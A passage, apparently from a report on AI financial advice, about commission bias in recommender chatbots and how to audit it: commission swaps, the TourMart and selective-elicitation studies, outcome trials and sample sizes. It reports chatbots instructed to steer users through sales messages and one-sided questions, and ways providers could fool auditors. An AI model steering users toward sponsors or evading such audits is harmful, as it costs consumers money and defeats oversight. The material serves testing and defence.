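In principle, a firm could adopt such an objective without earning less. In the card debt example, ranking by commission brings in $16 per person and leaves the average consumer $1.60 better off. A provider that refused all commissions and charged each person $16 would earn just as much, and the average consumer would still be $26 better off. So there is enough money to pay for a loyal recommender, although collecting it is harder.

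A subscription gives the provider no reason to prefer one product to another. But $5 a month costs $60 a year, more than the $42 that the average person gains in the example. The subscription makes sense only if the recommender handles several decisions a year or gets more people to act on its advice. The provider also earns more when subscribers stay, and a person who has cleared her debts may cancel, so the provider could be tempted to keep her worried about money.

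A flat fee for each piece of advice avoids that temptation because the provider would earn as much for suggesting option D as for anything else. But once paid, the provider has little reason to follow up. Many people also refuse to pay for advice up front, as the UK found after it banned commissions. In the example, 950 people in 1,000 would pay $16 and never take the transfer. The provider could instead charge only the 50 who took it, at $320 each out of their $840, but then it would profit from overstating what people save.

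Charging every lender the same commission can still produce a bad ranking. If A, B and C all paid $150, a provider that ranked by revenue would put the rewards card first, because it has the highest acceptance rate. With equal commissions, revenue depends only on the number of sales, so they are useful only when something other than revenue decides the ranking. Fees based on the assets a firm manages have a similar problem. Feng and colleagues note that these fees replace sales commissions but leave robo-advisers with a reason to recommend their own company's funds.

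A publicly funded recommender wouldn't need to earn money from consumers or lenders. The UK already has MoneyHelper, a free guidance service funded by levies on the financial industry. A public recommender wouldn't lose revenue if its advice were dull or out of date, and officials who fear blame might avoid naming products at all. It could still tell people to use idle cash to pay off their credit cards.

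## Testing whether a deployed system serves consumers

A provider with a good objective still needs to check how the finished system affects its customers. The usual check, an A/B test that measures conversion, can't distinguish a better match from successful steering.

Suppose a site tests two changes to its page. One tells people who qualify for the balance transfer (option A) that they do, and the other puts the rewards card (option C) in a brighter box. Each change leads 10 more people in every 1,000 to take the product it promotes, but the first leaves those ten customers $8,400 better off in total, while the second leaves its ten $600 worse off. A longer or larger test would measure the rise in conversions more precisely but would not reveal this difference.

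### Swapping the commissions

A more direct test changes who pays the provider and leaves everything else alone:

1. Fix a test consumer, with a given income, debts and credit score, and a list of products.
2. Record what the system recommends with the real commissions.
3. Exchange the commissions of two products, leave their prices and terms unchanged, and run the system again.
4. Repeat with many consumers and many lists of products.

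If changing only the commission changes the recommendation, commission influenced it. This is a problem even when the original recommendation was the better one, because the consumer was getting it only by luck.

The fourth step matters because a biased system can pass with one list and fail with another. Take a provider that adds expected commission to expected consumer gain with equal weight. With all four options from the $4,000 card debt available, it recommends the balance transfer both before and after options A and B exchange commissions. But suppose the cardholder doesn't qualify for the transfer, and the loan (B) and the rewards card (C) exchange commissions instead:

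| Option | Score before the swap | Score after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| B: loan | $17.60 | $5.60 |
| C: rewards card | $4.80 | $40.80 |
| D: repay $500 | $12.00 | $12.00 |

The recommendation moves from the loan to a card that leaves its holders $60 worse off.

An auditor also has to rule out other reasons for a change. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor needs to run each version many times. The auditor should also shuffle the list of products, because *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, found a strong bias towards whichever product came first.

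The same audit measures the effect of a marketing cue by the price premium it can offset, and this method would work well for commissions. The auditor could raise a lender's commission by $100, then raise the price of its loan until the system stops recommending it. If that takes an extra $60, then the $100 increase in commission offsets $60 of added cost to the borrower in the system's recommendations.

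A swap can't detect a bias that no longer depends on the commission. For example, a model that learned to favour high-fee funds from the records of commission-paid advisers will keep favouring them whatever the commission file contains. If commissions influence the system only through retraining, the swap has no effect until the provider retrains the model. The test also misses products that never reached the list.

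### TourMart, a test of travel assistants

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) reports the most detailed published test of this kind, on chatbots that sell hotels and flights. It swaps the sales message instead of the commission. A language model told to maximise the platform's commission recommends a travel bundle to a simulated traveller and writes a message about it. The test compares that message with a plain template that gives the bundle's price, commission rate and extras, keeping the traveller and the bundle the same.

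A second language model plays the traveller. It reads each message and rates the bundle's fit and risk, its trust in the message, and how urgent the purchase feels. A fixed formula converts these ratings into money and determines whether the traveller accepts. Suppose a traveller with a $1,000 budget will accept a bundle only if it is worth at least $50 more than its price, and this one is worth $30 more. If the message raises her rating of the bundle's fit by 0.7, on a scale from −1 to 1, the formula adds $21, which brings the total to $51, and she accepts.

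Liu ran the test on 143 pairs in which the traveller was close to the point of accepting:

| Model playing the traveller | Accepted after plain template | Accepted after sales message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 48.95% | 56.64% | +7.69 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.84% | 64.34% | +3.50 points |

With Qwen, 12 travellers accepted only after the sales message and one only after the template, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With Llama, five accepted only after the sales message and none only after the template, too few to be significant under the rule Liu had set in advance. Liu later extended the Llama test to 270 pairs and found a significant difference of 2.96 points.

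Liu suggests that a compliance report could quote the first result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 paired sessions. That would mislead most readers, because Liu chose sessions in which a small push could change the answer, and the rate among all customers would probably be lower. The size of the effect also depends on a formula whose weights Liu chose, and the study had no human travellers to check the formula against. By Liu's keyword filter, 55.9% of the sales messages hedged or said that nothing suited the traveller, far above the 20% limit the paper sets for a valid test.

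For lending, the test's most important limitation is that it holds the recommended bundle fixed. As Liu acknowledges, it measures the effect of the message, not the platform's choice of what to recommend. A loan assistant could recommend whichever lender pays the platform most, describe the loan in measured terms, and still pass the test.

A version for loans would therefore have to swap the commissions themselves and let the system choose again. It would need applicants with realistic credit files, each lender's approval rules, and the total cost of every loan including fees, and it should include the option of not borrowing. The applicants' wording should come from real people, because it affects the advice. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Financial Advice* that GPT-5.2 recommended different shares of equities to men and women. Two-thirds of the gap came from differences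 in the prompts they wrote, which an auditor who wrote every prompt would miss, and one-third came from attaching a gender to identical prompts.

### The same idea with real people

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested a chatbot on people choosing between two funds that tracked the same invented index. The first fund charged 2 units on each payment and 9% of the final value, while the second charged 6 units and 3%. Participants first decided how much to invest in each of six periods, and that amount determined which fund was better. Someone who invests 45 units a period keeps the equivalent of 39.13 after fees in the first fund and 37.83 in the second. At 100 units a period, the second fund is better, with 91.18 kept compared with 89.18 in the first. The better fund pays more however the index moves, so the researchers could tell which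 fund each participant should choose without knowing their attitude to risk.

A random draw decided which fund the chatbot promoted. Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better fund. The share was 87% when the chatbot promoted the better fund and 34% when it promoted the worse one. Among participants who learned that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice, the shares were almost the same, at 90% and 35%.

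The group without advice is useful because it shows that the chatbot helped people when it promoted the right fund and harmed them when it promoted the wrong one. Comparing only the two chatbots would show only that their results differed. The researchers told the chatbot which fund to promote, so the experiment measures how far people follow a biased assistant and does not test whether a commission would make an assistant biased.

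Greubel and colleagues also propose a simpler check that needs no swap. A firm should not recommend a product when an available equivalent never pays the client less and sometimes pays more, unless the firm records a reason specific to that client. This check would catch a recommendation of the fund that charges 0.6% when an identical one charges 0.1%. It would catch far fewer poor loan recommendations, because loans usually differ in several ways.

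### Which questions the assistant asks

A neutral ranking can still favour a sponsor if the assistant asked the wrong questions beforehand. Li (2026) built a small artificial test of this in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*. Each case has two products scored on three features and a simulated shopper with a hidden weight for each feature. An assistant asks the shopper one question, and the shopper answers honestly. A separate recommender then sees the products and the answer but not who the sponsor is.

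In one example, headphones A are better on the first feature, headphones B are more comfortable, and both have the same battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares mostly about comfort and one who cares mostly about the first feature both answer comfort, because battery life matters least to each of them. The recommender therefore picks B for both. On Li's scale, the shopper who cares mostly about comfort gets 0.801 from B and would have got 0.530 from A, but the other shopper gets only 0.525 from B and would have got 0.760 from A.

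Li compared three sets of instructions to the assistant across 40 cases:

| Instruction | Sponsored product chosen | Change in shopper's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a useful question | 40% | – |
| The platform benefits from one product, but stay helpful | 40% | None |
| Ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's | 70% | −0.0547 |

The targeted questions harmed the shopper in 12 cases and helped in none. The mild commercial instruction changed no choices, so the study shows that questions can steer people but doesn't show that assistants with sponsors will use questions to do so. The 40 cases also share one template and cover only 20 combinations of products and preferences.

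To run this test on a loan assistant, an auditor would keep the borrower and the loans fixed, change which lender is the sponsor, and compare the questions the assistant asks. An assistant sponsored by a fast but expensive lender might ask whether the borrower cares more about speed or a fixed payment, and never ask about total cost. The auditor would then supply the borrower's answer to the unasked question and see whether the recommendation changes. In Li's study, a neutral follow-up question, asked whenever the first answer left too much doubt, removed nearly all the harm.

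Li points out that an outside auditor can't see what a real shopper values. This is less of a problem for debt, since most borrowers want to pay less, and a test borrower's balances and interest rates are known. Omitted questions are harder to detect. If no lender pays for option D, the assistant may never ask any borrower about idle cash, and changing the sponsor won't reveal the omission.

### Measuring what happens to customers

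Neither of these tests shows whether customers end up better off. To find out, the provider has to withhold its recommendations from a random group of customers and compare their fees, arrears, diversification and returns after costs with those of customers who receive recommendations. The comparison must include everyone in each group, because people who follow a recommendation differ from people who ignore it.

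Intuit Credit Karma's savings figure illustrates the problem with having no comparison group. In Singh's *Less Debt, More Clarity, and a Plan for Your Paycheck*, the company says members save an average of $232 a month when they use its Debt Assistant to find a better offer. According to a footnote, the average covers only people for whom the tool found a loan that reduced their interest or monthly payment. It therefore leaves out members who found nothing better, and some members who found a better loan might have found the same one elsewhere.

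A lower monthly payment isn't always a saving. Suppose a borrower owes $10,000 at 18% with three years left, and replaces the loan with a five-year loan at 16%. Her payment falls by $118 a month, but she pays about $1,580 more interest in total.

The best-known study of a robo-adviser's effects, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019), shows why a test should measure effects on different groups of clients as well as the average effect. A stockbroker in India offered clients a free tool that calculated a portfolio from their existing stocks and up to 15 others, then placed all the trades with one click. Clients who held few stocks became better diversified and earned better returns, while those who were already well diversified traded more.

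In the 2018 working paper by D'Acunto and colleagues, clients with one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held. Those with more than ten paid more in trading fees without earning better returns. Logins rose in every group, so a provider that tracked engagement would have counted the tool as a success for all of them.

Clients who chose the tool were already better investors than those who didn't, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. The researchers instead compared clients who answered a promotional call from the broker's staff and used the tool during it with clients who missed such a call on the same day. In this comparison, clients with few stocks still became more diversified, but the fall in volatility disappeared. The comparison still isn't random, because it leaves out clients who answered but declined the tool, while the group who missed the call includes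 people who would have declined.

Newer experiments assign people at random. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), customers of a German savings bank invested in personal loans with money the researchers gave them. Customers followed the advice more closely, and did better financially, when a banker had the final say over the AI's advice than when it came from the AI alone. The researchers attribute this mainly to emotional trust, not to a belief that the advice was better. The same trust could make bad advice more harmful. Every group received advice, so the experiment compares ways of giving advice and gives less evidence about how customers would do without any.

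In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean pension savers make an initial choice, then gave each an aggressive or a conservative AI portfolio. About 37% of the difference between the two portfolios carried through to the savers' final choices. The aggressive advice raised expected return and risk, with no detectable change in return per unit of risk. A test based only on returns in a good year would therefore favour the riskier adviser. The pension balances were hypothetical, though participants could earn a bonus.

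A field experiment on overdrafts comes closer to measuring welfare, because hardly anyone wants to pay an overdraft fee. In *Using AI and Behavioral Finance to Cope with Limited Attention*, Ben-David, Mintz and Sade sent reminders to randomly chosen users of a North American personal finance app and found that the reminders helped, especially when they were simple. Hebrew University's *Navigating Financial Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the sample included over 39,000 users and that those with higher incomes and credit scores were more likely to act. A good average result can therefore hide a group that gains little, as with the robo-adviser.

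An outcome test can still pass a bad recommender if it only compares the recommender with showing nothing. In the card debt example, ranking by commission leaves the average consumer $1.60 better off than showing nothing, but ranking by consumer gain would have left her $42 better off. A provider should therefore include a third group that sees a ranking made without using commissions.

### How many people a test needs

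Serious harm is often rare, which makes it hard to detect. For a yes-or-no outcome such as missing a payment, a common approximation is:

people needed in each group = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Here *p* is the average rate in the two groups and *d* is the difference the test should detect. With groups of the size the formula gives, the test has an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose 2% of people miss a payment without the recommender and 2.5% with it. Then *p* is 0.0225, *d* is 0.005, and each group needs about 14,000 people.

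If the harm falls only on the 10% of people who accept a recommendation, and their rate of harm rises by half a percentage point, the difference across everyone is only 0.05 points. The test then needs more than a million people in each group, so only the largest providers could run it alone.

One remedy is to study people at higher risk. If the rates were 20% and 25%, about 1,100 people in each group would be enough. Ben-David and colleagues' 2020 working paper on the overdraft experiment describes using an algorithm to pick users likely to overdraw. Results from such a group apply only to similar people, but these are often the people a provider should worry about most.

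Even a large trial can be too small to detect effects on rare harms. Chi (2026), in *The Impact of AI Integration in Personal Finance Education*, registered a trial with about 2,500 students in 70 course sections, half of which add ten finance chatbots to the usual course. It runs until May 2027 and will check the credit records of students who consent. The trial can detect effects of 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations on its main outcomes, financial knowledge and competence. If the same limits applied to missed payments and 5% of students missed one, the chatbots would have to cut that rate by 3 to 5 percentage points for the trial to detect the effect, which would mean preventing most or nearly all missed payments.

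Commission swaps need far fewer cases because the same test consumer appears on both sides of the comparison. This makes them better for finding rare steering, as long as the auditor doesn't treat a changed recommendation as a measure of the consumer's loss.

### Who should run the tests

The provider can run all of these tests most cheaply, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. An outsider is more independent and can see much less:

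| Test | What an outsider can do alone | What requires the provider's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Commission swap | Pose as different customers and compare recommendations | See the commission contracts and change the commissions in a working copy |
| Questions | Record what the assistant asks | See the hidden instructions and change the sponsor |
| Outcomes | Give random volunteers access and follow them | Withhold recommendations from random customers and link them to credit records |

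The most credible arrangement would split the work between the provider and an independent auditor. The provider would run the outcome experiment, because it controls which recommendations each consumer sees, after registering the groups, the outcomes and the length of the test. The auditor would choose the test consumers and run the swaps on a copy of the live system. A regulator could require both tests and combine results from small firms. The Consumer Duty already requires British firms to monitor customers' outcomes, so much of their extra work would be the random comparison.

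Credit records matter because a provider sees only its own accounts. A borrower may pay the recommended loan on time by falling behind on her rent or a credit card. But linking people's records to what they told a chatbot creates a serious privacy risk, so the auditor should get the linked data without names and use it only for the test.

### How a provider could pass without helping anyone

A provider that knows the tests can move its conflict of interest somewhere they don't cover. For example, a lender could replace its $400 commission with an annual marketing payment. The commission file would then show zero for its loan, and a swap would not reveal the conflict. An auditor therefore needs to see every payment from a lender, not just the payments for each sale.

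The provider could also give the auditor a cleaner version of the system than its customers use. Replaying a random sample of real conversations through the auditor's copy would help expose this. Liu warns that a firm could train its assistant on TourMart's steering score and make it better at selling.

A system that recommends the same card to everybody would pass a commission swap despite being useless, because it doesn't respond to commissions or to anything about the customer. The auditor should also vary facts that ought to matter, such as whether the customer has savings, and check that the recommendation changes.

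The result of an outcome test depends on when outcomes are measured and which customers are included. A card that charges 0% for a year and 24% afterwards looks excellent if the test ends after 12 months. A provider could also limit the trial to customers with high credit scores, who rarely miss payments whatever the system recommends. Registering the plan in advance prevents the provider from choosing the dates after seeing the results, but an independent reviewer still has to judge whether the plan was sensible.

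A system can easily pass a review that looks only at its final recommendation. Li asked a language model to judge 20 of the conversations with targeted questions, and it found the recommendation consistent with the shopper's answers in all 20, even though the shopper had lost a meaningful amount in five of them. When asked about the one-sided questions, the same model noticed them in every case, so a reviewer should assess the whole conversation.

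Customer ratings are even weaker evidence. Credit Karma reports that 94% of members who use its chatbot rate it positively. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the neutrally presented chatbot 4.08 out of 5 on average when it promoted the better fund, and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.
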